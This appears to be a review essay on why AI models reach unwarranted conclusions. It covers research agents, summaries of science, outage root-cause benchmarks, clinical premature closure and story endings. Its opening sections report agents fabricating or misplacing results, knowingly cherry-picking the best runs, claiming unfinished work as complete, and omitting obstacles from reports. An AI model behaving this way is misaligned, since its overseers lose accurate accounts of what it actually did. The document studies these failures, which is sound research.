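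Chance is unlikely to explain every case. The altered numbers stay close to real results, so they may match more often than invented numbers would, and the baseline's fidelity score is too specific a match to dismiss. But one paper's "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which looks like coincidence. The sample also leaves out whole numbers, such as a count of seeds, and any unrun experiment that a paper describes only in words. The study shows that misplaced numbers are a real problem, but we probably can't tell from it how many of the others were invented.

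Genre expectations could cause either kind of error by leading an agent to fill an empty table cell with the nearest available number. Careless bookkeeping could also cause both. But careless errors should make the agent's method look worse about as often as they make it look better, while errors from an expectation of success should mostly make it look better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not report which direction the errors went.

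In InnovationEval, a study from the research group Epoch AI, agents overstated their results. They trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. When the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the improvement remained. The agents' transcripts show that they knew they were doing this, so it was not a bookkeeping error. They may have learned the habit from published research, or they may just have been trying to get a higher score.

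In MLR-Bench (Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents are given 201 topics from machine-learning workshops and must propose an idea, test it and write the paper. Lee and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80 percent of the tasks given to coding agents. This often-quoted figure includes both results that never existed and results that do not hold up, so it is an upper limit on the share of those tasks with invented results.

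### Claims that the work is finished

An agent can also report unfinished work as complete because it believes it has finished. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checking in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then based its completion check on the script's list instead of the plan. The check counted 41 of 41 runs as complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Any claim of completeness based on that check would be false because of the faulty check, not because of a convention of scientific writing.

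The benchmark's procedure may encourage such claims. When an agent stops, the software restarts it, up to five times, and asks it to assess its own submission. The restarts end early only if the agent judges the work complete.

In the benchmark FrontierChallenge, 75.5 percent of the Claude Code runs that did not pass ended with a claim of completion. This figure may overstate the tendency to write a successful ending, because the benchmark's criterion for passing is strict and partial scores were high. An agent that met nearly every requirement and overlooked one would also claim completion in good faith. Whether a claim counts as unwarranted closure depends on what the agent had seen when it made the claim. The claim would be unsupported if the agent's own log showed a failed test, but a misread requirement would suggest an ordinary mistake.

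Omitted obstacles are easier to interpret, because the agent has run into them. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two of them it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. Leaving out a missing file makes the report look more finished than the work was, as a genre prior would. But the result does not show that the form of the report caused the omissions, and several explanations could account for why the instructions worked. Instructions can curb this tendency, though they only partly curbed the one in Jr. AI Scientist.

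### Agents that gave up their positive claims

In two detailed case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents gave up positive claims when the evidence turned against them. If the agents simply reproduced the positive endings of published papers, they should have held on to those claims. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and allowed it six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

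One question was how to control a language model's "persona", the character it displays. The agent planned to report that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviors, but dropped this claim when an early test found no effect. Later it compared its approach with a rival method on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new main claim. Near the end, it spent nine hours testing one more method and recorded that the method failed.

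The other agent had to design a detector for changes in a tabular model's input data. It dropped each of its initial ideas as the experiments failed, and committed to writing a paper with a negative result. When a repeat on a second model seemed to reverse that result, the agent could easily have gone back to claiming a positive one, but it checked the statistics and found an error.

Kirgis and colleagues checked the raw model calls and the agents' code and found no experiments hidden or misrepresented to support a better story. Before the runs, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick or otherwise massage their results. In five cases, subagents, the helper models to which an agent delegates work, invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

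Unlike the writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist, these agents could still run experiments while they wrote, which may be important. When the first AI review of the persona paper recommended rejection, the agent ran the stronger tests that the reviewer wanted. The writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist had a fixed set of results, so it could only admit a gap in the evidence, argue around it or make something up. The improvement could also be due to these agents' newer model.

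But using a newer model does not guarantee honest reporting. The same Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its submissions to Into the Unknown, and in 9 of them it claimed work it had not done. The results differ partly because the standards did. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception meant to improve the story, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between paper and files. The tasks and surrounding software also differed. Two case studies are too few to show how often agents behave this well, although a later run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honestly reported negative finding.

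The case studies are strong evidence against a fixed tendency to report positive results. They are weaker evidence against a tendency to draw conclusions, because a negative paper has a conclusion too. After its attempts at a detector failed, the second agent argued that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that claim "a huge leap". The evidence showed only that these particular signals had failed.

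Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agent no option to abstain, which they acknowledge may have led it to write up a negative result. They add that a human researcher might have used the remaining time to try something else. The agent's own AI reviewer had objected in its final review that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The agent submitted the paper with 59 percent of its budget for model use unspent.

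## Do summaries conclude more than the papers they summarize?

Overstatement is easier to check in a summary than in a research agent's report of its own results. Checking the agent's report requires searching its code and logs, while a reader can compare a summary directly with its source, which is in the model's context and usually states its own conclusion. If the summary concludes more than the source, the model added the difference. This comparison measures only whether the summary is faithful to the paper, and the paper's own data may not support its conclusion.

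### Generalized conclusions in 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*, along with 100 full medical articles. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and three of them also wrote 600 summaries of the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee chose the four oldest models in January 2024 and tested the six newest in March 2025, so all ten are now old.

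They counted a text as having a "generalized conclusion" if it stated a result as a generic (a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"), in the present tense, or as a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that among women with a history of gestational diabetes, each additional "optimal modifiable factor" was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that for such women every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The summary keeps the restriction to these women but turns an association found in one sample into a general causal claim.

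The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 percent did.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy | Odds ratio against the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% | 1.7 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested | 2.6 |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | 0.9 (not significant) |
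| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | 2.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | 2.3 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% | 3.2 |

The odds ratios come from a regression that adjusts for the prompt and other settings, and for the older models it also includes the multidisciplinary abstracts. For all models together, the ratio was 2. LLaMA 3.3's share of 89 percent is about four and a half times the abstracts' 20 percent. Its odds ratio of 39 is much larger because odds grow much faster than percentages near the top of the scale.

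The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, where temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The odds nearly doubled when the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation.

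### How much of this is verb tense?

A summary could count as overgeneralized just for changing the tense. In one of the study's examples, an abstract says that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary keeps the comparison and the population, and attributes the claim to the paper it summarizes, but says the surgery "is associated" with less cancer.

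Whether a summary was classified as overgeneralized may have depended entirely on tense. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense, under every prompt. If so, tense would also help explain why 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, since top medical journals often prefer the past tense. But the use of generics changed too. With the plain request, 51 of GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries added a generic that wasn't in the abstract, while 17 dropped one.

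A follow-up survey gives another reason to doubt the coding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked laypeople and experts how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect. Sixty-four percent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6 percent chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". The earlier study would probably have counted both as generalized conclusions, because it lists a similar sentence by LLaMA 3.3 ("the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective") as an overgeneralization. It therefore counts as errors some sentences worded the way most respondents preferred.

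### Results from 2026

Newer studies measure the strength of claims more directly. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had a judge model compare how certain a text sounded before and after rewriting. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano, a small Gemini 3.1 model and two open models. When these models summarized, paraphrased or simplified 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The judge has been validated on single sentences but not yet on whole documents.

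Belem and colleagues also found that a temperature of 0 made distortion worse in single sentences, mostly by increasing certainty. The 2025 result was the opposite, so a low temperature is not a dependable remedy. The studies used different measures and models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied longer reports that draw on many sources. The researchers used software to extract each report's main conclusions, search the cited documents for evidence on both sides, and score overstatement from 1 to 5. On the largest of four sets of questions, 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially overstated. The figure was about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. One report stated that a method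 "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to its sources, the method only reduces. In a sample, a human annotator confirmed only 62 percent of the scores of 3 or more, so the true rates may be lower.

Many of these agents had not read what they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent of the pages it cited and GPT-5.6 Luna 19 percent, so the models probably never received many of the papers' qualifications. But when Singha Roy and colleagues put the full documents in Sonnet 5's context, the share of overstated conclusions fell only from 61 to 51 percent. Adding instructions to match claims to the evidence lowered it to 25 percent. Missing evidence therefore explains only part of the overstatement, at least for this model.

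*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no hallucinations or distortions when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about papers on microbes and cancer. This does not contradict the other results, because a specific question leaves less room for a sweeping conclusion than a request for a summary does.

### Does the genre favor general statements?

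Overgeneral summaries have three main explanations. The genre may favor general statements, the model may copy overstatement from its source, or post-training may favor bold and simple prose.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that part of what Peters and Chin-Yee measured is "summaries behaving like summaries", judged against unusually restrained abstracts. If genre is part of the cause, human summaries should generalize too. Peters and Chin-Yee compared medical articles with expert summaries of them from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions, but the odds of such conclusions were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'.

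This is good evidence that a summary doesn't have to generalize. It is weaker evidence against a genre prior, because *Journal Watch* experts write for clinicians, while a model asked for a summary may also draw on press releases and popular science.

Belem and colleagues gave five models the same 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked for either a paraphrase or a version written as if for *The New York Times*. On average across the models, 27 percent of the paraphrases and 40 percent of the news versions sounded more certain than the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Gemini model, which had some of the largest changes in certainty, used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered".

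The difference of 13 percentage points is some of the best evidence that genre cues affect how strongly a model states a conclusion. However, a request to write for a newspaper is also an instruction about style, so the models may partly have been following that instruction. The news genre cannot explain the 27 percent in plain paraphrases. Human-written news versions of the findings changed the certainty, in either direction, in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the models, so the models were not simply matching human journalism. This comparison is rough because the journalists may have had more context than one sentence.

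### Do models copy overstatement from the source?

Abstracts of trials with nonsignificant results often contain spin, so they can be used to test whether models copy it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 spun abstracts of cancer trials whose main results were not significant. Researchers had rewritten each one without spin for an earlier study, at nearly the same length. One spun abstract concludes that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewritten version says it "was not more effective".

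The 22 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, could often recognize spin. They labeled 67 percent of the abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled 97 percent correctly. But they still rated the treatment's likely benefit an average of 3.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the abstract was spun. The difference was 0.7 points for human experts in the earlier study. Even the models that detected spin well were more susceptible to it than the experts.

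Some of this difference may be a reasonable response to the text, because the rewriting sometimes changed which results appeared. In one pair, the spun version highlights a subgroup in which a screening method detected more disease, while the neutral version gives the nonsignificant overall result. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 for the spun version and 3 for the neutral one. But the experts read the same pairs, so the change in results cannot easily explain why the models reacted more strongly than the experts did.

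When Yun and colleagues had the models check for spin before rating the benefit, the average difference fell to 1.1 points. The models could evidently use what they had learned about spin, but did not do so reliably unless prompted.

The models also summarized both versions for a fifth-grader. Three models rated the treatment's benefit from the summaries alone, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rater, when the source was spun. These differences are close to those for the original abstracts, which suggests that most of the spin passed into the summaries. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models amplified it. No people rated the summaries, and the model raters were susceptible to spin.

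A second test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research showed the same pattern, with smaller differences of 0.8 to 1.7 points. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions this time, and it may have removed less of the spin.

Copying from the source can therefore explain why a plain-language summary overstates a trial, but not the generalizations that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, which were absent from the texts being summarized.

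A model may also learn overstatement from the abstracts used to train it. According to *Less is More* (2026), datasets for scientific summarization commonly treat an article's abstract as its ideal summary, although some abstracts conclude more than the article supports. A model trained on articles paired with such abstracts would learn a genre expectation that a good summary can go beyond its source.

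A model that sees only a paper's abstract may overstate the paper even if it summarizes the abstract faithfully. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, at least in some fields. The test used one model and journals from one publisher.

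### Does post-training favor bold, simple prose?

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that post-training is the cause, because people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. They point out that most newer models generalized more than older ones. With the same medical abstracts and the plain request, the share rose from 51 percent for LLaMA 2 to 89 percent for LLaMA 3.3, and from 19 percent for Claude 2 to 40 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But successive versions differ in their pretraining data and size as well as their post-training. ChatGPT-4.5 also goes against the trend, at 41 percent compared with 65 percent for ChatGPT-4o.

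In the 2026 survey, when asked how to report the same medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52 percent of the time. One of its answers included the explanation that hedging can "dilute the message" for readers who aren't experts. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the human respondents and chose "This study suggests" 56 percent of the time. As with the research agents, a shared scientific literature cannot by itself explain the difference between the two models, but post-training might. However, a model's stated preference may not match how it summarizes, and Peters and colleagues did not test this.

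The instructions halved Sonnet 5's overstated conclusions, so the model can write more careful conclusions than it does by default. That default could come from post-training or from expectations about research reports learned in pretraining. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same papers to a model before and after post-training, which none of these studies did.

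## Do models name a cause or a diagnosis when the record does not show one?

A document to be summarized usually states a conclusion, which a model can copy or exaggerate. Outage logs and descriptions of early symptoms often don't, so a model must either infer a conclusion or report that the record doesn't establish one. In tests that allow models to report this, they do so much less often than they should. But most of these tests also ask for an answer, which makes it hard to separate the document's influence from the request's.

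### Why a postmortem needs a cause

A typical example in CloudIR-Bench is Google's public report on delayed Gmail deliveries in April 2022. After a summary and a description of the impact, Tran and colleagues list the root cause (a configuration change that disrupted how Gmail manages traffic), the mitigation (engineers reversed the change) and measures against a recurrence, such as rolling out future changes in stages. Engineers can sometimes restore a service without understanding the failure, as with the restart in the payment example, but they can't do much to prevent a recurrence until they know its cause. A postmortem that gives no root cause will therefore have little under "Lessons learned".

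To find incident reports for SLS-Bench, Iakovlev and colleagues used a prompt that counts a document as a good postmortem only if it explains why the incident happened, and speculation alone isn't enough. They wanted to write scripts that reproduce the logs of each incident, but this rule also excludes honest reports on unexplained outages.

### Predicting a cause from the symptoms

To turn incident reports into test questions, Tran and colleagues deleted the sentences in each summary that revealed the cause or the fix. GPT-4.1 condensed the rest, and the tested models had to state the root cause from the title and this shortened summary. The text they received mostly described symptoms, which often fit many causes.

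The researchers checked 375 of these answers by hand, covering three models and 125 incidents. Only 99 named the right cause, and only 7 of those were precise. In 16 answers, or 4 percent, the models declined to name a cause for lack of evidence. The other 260 answers were wrong. The annotators attributed 84 of them to hallucinations and 73 to reasoning errors, and could not identify the type of error in 103. When the models had to state how engineers fixed the problem, they declined in only 6 of 375 answers, and 177 answers were wrong because of hallucinations.

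In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, a system that distributes traffic among servers. A model attributed the outage to a failure in file uploads, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". The first half of the answer repeats the symptom, and the second half lists most of the possible locations of the fault. Tran and colleagues observe that root causes often take the form "A due to B", where A is the consequence and B is the cause. Models tend to copy A from the summary and fail to identify B. The answer about file uploads still scored well on the benchmark's automatic measures, which are based on similarity of wording.

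A genre prior would produce answers that have the form of a root cause but almost none of the content. The task could also produce them, because the researchers asked the models for a cause and counted declining as incorrect. Nearly every incident in the dataset also had a known cause, since Tran and colleagues had screened out reports without one. It was therefore correct to assume that a cause existed, but the models mostly named the wrong one.

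*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* has a similar limitation. It covers 300 faults in two cloud applications, and each fault has a single real cause. Six open models received alerts drawn from logs, performance metrics and request traces, and could consult a map of how the system's parts depend on each other. They had to return three ranked hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault, the path by which it spread and a justification. Over 48,000 runs, the best model included the right component and type among its three hypotheses 36 percent of the time on the easier application and 9 percent on the harder one. Random guessing would achieve 6 percent on the easier application and 0.4 percent on the harder one.

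GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. One of these, "evidential insufficiency", means that a hypothesis relies on evidence too weak or unspecific to support it. On average, the most common group of failures consisted of evidential insufficiency, fabricated evidence, unsupported causal links and causes that come after their effects. Overall, a run had about five of the 16 kinds.

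Runs with insufficient evidence were more likely than others to include a correct hypothesis. The researchers explain that the task required three hypotheses even when a model was confident in only one, so a model could have good evidence for its first hypothesis and then add two more without it. Some of the unsupported causes therefore result from the required output format. Anchoring, in which a model fixes on one hypothesis too early, was a better predictor of incorrect answers, since runs with this failure were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be correct.

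### Error messages that became news

Outside benchmarks, a model can also invent an account of material that it should have recognized as a sign of a malfunction. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes several such cases in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its user regular digests.

In one nightly job, language models looked for patterns across about 290 notes. A malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake put the server's error text where the job expected material from the notes. The model that wrote the final digest turned this text into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. On another occasion, a model writing the evening digest saw a list of research papers relevant to the user's project. It inferred that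 the project had been released and announced a version that existed only in an internal change log.

Both digests presented a complete story that the input did not support, as a genre prior would predict. However, the first prompt also asked the model to find signals, so the model may have been following that instruction. Wu blames the surrounding software for supplying bad input, and the most important repair was to redirect the logging output. This changed the input but not the genre, so we can't tell whether the same model would have recognized the errors when writing something other than a digest.

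In a third case, a backup script wrote the text, not a language model. The model call for a weekly review had failed, so the script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The review looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks. Readers can evidently assume that a text has the content of a finished report because it has the form of one, whether or not a model wrote it.

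Wu's own postmortems also illustrate the pressure to find a cause. The study includes only incidents with a completed postmortem, and the rules for writing one require a full causal chain with a trigger, an "amplifier" that spread the problem and a "concealer" that hid it. Wu reports that nearly every incident had these three layers, but the rules required the writers to look for all three. Claude helped write the postmortems, and no independent annotators checked the classification.

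The same rules did not always lead to a hasty conclusion. When backups to an external drive kept failing, Wu and Claude rejected six explanations in turn as new data contradicted them. They found the cause, a restriction in the operating system, only after 60 days. Unlike a model with a fixed set of logs, they could keep collecting evidence, as could the research agents that were still able to run experiments.

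### Do models invent the lessons too?

Invented "lessons learned" are an obvious case of unwarranted closure, but nobody appears to have measured how often models write them. CloudIR-Bench records preventive measures for 555 of its 950 incidents, but Tran and colleagues asked the models only for causes and fixes. The closest evidence is the model's account of how engineers resolved the file attachment problem, which ends with "a post-mortem analysis to improve future response processes". The summary did not mention an analysis, and the phrase would suit any outage, but one answer is not enough to establish a tendency.

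Lessons are also harder to score than causes. "Improve monitoring" is reasonable advice after almost any outage, even an unexplained one, but adding an alert on pool usage is a lesson of the payment outage only if the connection pool ran out. A fair test would count only lessons that depend on a specific cause the record does not establish.

### Premature closure in medicine

Doctors have long worried about settling on a diagnosis too soon, an error called premature closure. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from anchoring, which means sticking to a first impression despite contrary information, and from search satisficing, which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation.

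Handler and colleagues use the term premature closure more broadly, for any response that commits to an answer or plan when it would be safer to ask, abstain, refuse or send the patient to urgent care. This includes following unsafe instructions, as in the appendicitis case.

Their simplest test used 990 multiple-choice questions from American licensing exams (MedQA) and African medical schools (AfriMed-QA). They removed the correct option from half the questions and told five models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an option for 55 to 81 percent of the altered MedQA questions and 53 to 82 percent of the altered AfriMed-QA questions.

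The other two tests were open-ended. One used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The other used 191 requests that physicians designed to elicit unsafe answers. The table shows each model's rate of premature closure with the ordinary prompt and with an added safety instruction.

| Model | MedQA without the correct option | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
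|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

For the exam questions, the safety instruction required models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. With this instruction, the five models still chose a wrong option 48 percent of the time on average, down from about 70 percent, on both sets of questions. Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer of the unaltered questions right. The other four could abstain more often while losing an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

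The safety instruction for the open-ended tests told models to recommend immediate care in emergencies and to admit when they lacked information. It lowered the HealthBench rates by only 4 to 8 points. The adversarial rates fell more, but every model still gave an inappropriate answer to most of those requests.

### Missing context and signs of danger

Physicians judged 361 HealthBench questions to be underspecified, meaning that a good answer would need more context. On average, models settled on an answer prematurely for 81 percent of those without signs of danger, but for only 19 percent of those that were potentially urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond well to explicit risk but overlook missing information when the situation seems harmless.

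The comparison exaggerates this difference because the two groups of questions had different criteria. A model counted as closing prematurely on a low-risk question if it answered without asking for clarification, but on an urgent question only if it gave advice without appropriately directing the patient to care. A model that immediately told an urgent patient to go to the hospital would therefore pass, even if it did not detect that information was missing.

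The low-risk criterion also includes answers that leave the diagnosis open. In one example from the study, a patient reported recurrent hand tremors with no clear cause. Grok 3 listed possible diagnoses, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. It should perhaps have asked a question first, but it did not settle on one diagnosis. The 81 percent figure therefore does not measure how often models name an unsupported diagnosis.

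The ordinary prompt's request for a "clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response" may also have encouraged models to answer. GPT-5.4 judged the answers behind the main results, including its own. Claude Opus 4.7, which was also tested, served as a second judge, and its judgments agreed reasonably well with GPT-5.4's.

### Stopping before the evidence is in

A doctor can usually order another test instead of guessing or abstaining. Braitsch and colleagues gave models the same option in 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the choice of long-term treatment. At every turn, a model could either request one item of information, such as a blood count or a biopsy, or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

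The 32 models obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last. They often committed to an answer after one or two requests, without seeing the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69), but requesting more might not have helped the others, because a better model may both request more and reason better.

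In most of the resulting errors, the diagnosis was not specific enough. Between the first and last rounds, the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 49 to 42 percent, but the share of entirely wrong ones also fell, from 17 to 12 percent. A typical model identified acute myeloid leukemia but left out the subtype and risk group, although the grading in the last round required both. The models had stopped too early, yet their diagnoses were often less specific than the evidence allowed. They also rarely invented findings, unlike the models that had to explain cloud outages.

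Braitsch and colleagues call premature closure, anchoring and search satisficing the dominant failures, but a grading model found errors in only 89 of 1,008 samples of reasoning. The reasoning was usually coherent given the information the tested model had requested. The grader assessed each diagnosis separately and may have missed poor decisions about when to stop requesting information.

Braitsch and colleagues suggest one explanation that is close to a genre prior. In their account, models learn mostly from complete cases, in which someone has already gathered the relevant findings, so they rarely see how a doctor decides what to look for. An incomplete record would then look like a finished case ready for diagnosis. The researchers did not test this idea. They also suggest that models get worse as conversations become longer, which could explain why the sharpest drop came in the last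 round.

Asking more questions does not necessarily solve the problem. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had six models interview simulated patients who had one to four conditions at once. No model identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10 percent of the interviews. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue for twenty questions with patients who had two conditions, it listed an average of only 1.3 correct diagnoses. The questions it asked after it would normally have stopped mostly added wrong diagnoses.

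Kesmen and colleagues also varied how interviews began. When patients had two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6 found the one behind the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other. When the opening included symptoms common to both, it found the other condition in 51 percent of cases, up from 37 percent. The first lines of a record can therefore affect the diagnosis even when the full record is the same. However, symptoms are evidence as well as cues, so this is an effect of the order of evidence rather than of genre.

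### When missing information becomes a "no"

A model can also settle a question by treating missing information as a negative answer. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) asked a model whether a fictional conference had published a paper with a certain phrase in its title. The model saw three titles, none containing the phrase. In one version, the titles came from the "master index" of the proceedings, which justifies answering no. In the other, they came from the "highlights digest", which lists only some papers, so the right answer is "unknown".

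Three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B, answered many pairs of this kind, in which only the type of source showed whether the list was complete. With a plain prompt, they were right about 87 to 100 percent of the complete sources. They were right far less often about the partial sources (Qwen 25 percent, Haiku 13 percent, Gemma 0 percent), so changing an index to a digest rarely changed the answer.

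The models did much better when the text stated whether the list was complete. After the researchers explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models answered both versions correctly in 95 to 100 percent of those pairs, but in only 6 to 15 percent of the pairs where they had to infer completeness from the type of source. They could apply the rule, but they failed to recognize that a digest leaves things out.

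Min and colleagues ran a similar test with real drug labels. One question was whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contained the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The subsection on blood pressure alone did not give a model enough information to answer. With the plain prompt, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for 41 percent of such excerpts and Gemma for 11 percent. Qwen did so for all of them, but mostly because it often answered "unknown", including for three quarters of the complete sections. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models answered correctly for every one of these excerpts.

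A similar mistake prolonged the backup failure that took Wu 60 days to explain. The operating system was blocking some of the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal. As in the conference example, an empty result looked like evidence that nothing was there. A general tendency to settle questions could explain these errors, but a preference for positive findings learned from published research can't, because the answer in each case was "no".

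### A promise of an answer

The exam questions are the best evidence here that models draw unsupported conclusions, because the instructions explicitly allowed them to abstain. They also suggest that genre plays a role, since ordinary exam questions have a correct option and a model that recognizes the format may expect one despite the instructions. But models could also have learned this behavior from tests that reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Some models may also have picked the least bad option because they were asked for the "best" answer.

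The results fit less well with the idea that a model has a single habit of answering that is equally strong in every situation. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of premature closure on the exam questions and the lowest on the adversarial requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate on the exam questions but the second highest on HealthBench. The kind of task clearly matters, although the tasks differed in content, risks and scoring as well as format.

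Genre may plausibly explain the contrast between low-risk and urgent questions too. Health articles about minor symptoms usually list possible causes and remedies, while those about chest pain tell the reader to seek help immediately. A model that reproduced these conventions would answer low-risk questions and direct people with urgent ones to seek help, without judging how much information it had. Handler and colleagues suggest that urgency is better represented both in the training data and in later alignment. If alignment is responsible, the pattern would come from how developers train assistants to handle emergencies.

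The index and the digest are the only pair in these studies that differ just in document type, and the models mostly ignored the difference. This is evidence against the idea that small models keep close track of what each kind of document contains. It is weaker evidence about genre priors, because the models read these documents and wrote only a label.

In the other studies, a helpful assistant and a writer who follows the conventions of the genre would usually both give an answer. Readers expect an exam question, a case report or a request for a root cause to lead to one, and an assistant that tries to satisfy its user would supply it. The two would behave differently when writing a document that conventionally leaves the diagnosis open, such as a letter referring a patient to a specialist for further tests, but none of these studies had a model write one.

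## Do models' stories resolve earlier and more neatly than human ones?

People who request a story, in contrast, rarely ask for a moral or a reconciliation, so a model that adds one is going beyond the request. Researchers can also give a model the premise of a human-written story and compare the two versions. The models' stories are usually tidier in these comparisons, though how much tidier depends on who the human writers are and how long the stories are.

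### Guessing the ending, sentence by sentence

Sui and colleagues call their repeated prediction of story endings the 100-Endings metric. It estimates how open a story still is at each sentence, from 10 to 99 percent of the text. At each position, a language model (Qwen3-32B) makes 100 independent predictions of the ending, at a high temperature so that they vary. A smaller model then compares each prediction with the actual rest of the story and decides whether they match. The share of misses is the "no-rate":

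no-rate(i) = (1/100) × Σ_j miss(i, j)

Here i is the position and j numbers the predictions from 1 to 100. The term miss(i, j) is 1 if prediction j doesn't match the rest of the story, and 0 if it does.

The late-stage no-rate is the average no-rate across positions in the last fifth of the text. Retention measures how much of the no-rate remains after a turn that makes the ending harder to guess. For each local peak in the no-rate, it is the lowest value within the next ten positions divided by the peak value.

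| Stories | Mean no-rate | Late-stage no-rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* (261) | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Tell Me a Story, amateur (100) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| StoryStar, amateur (100) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
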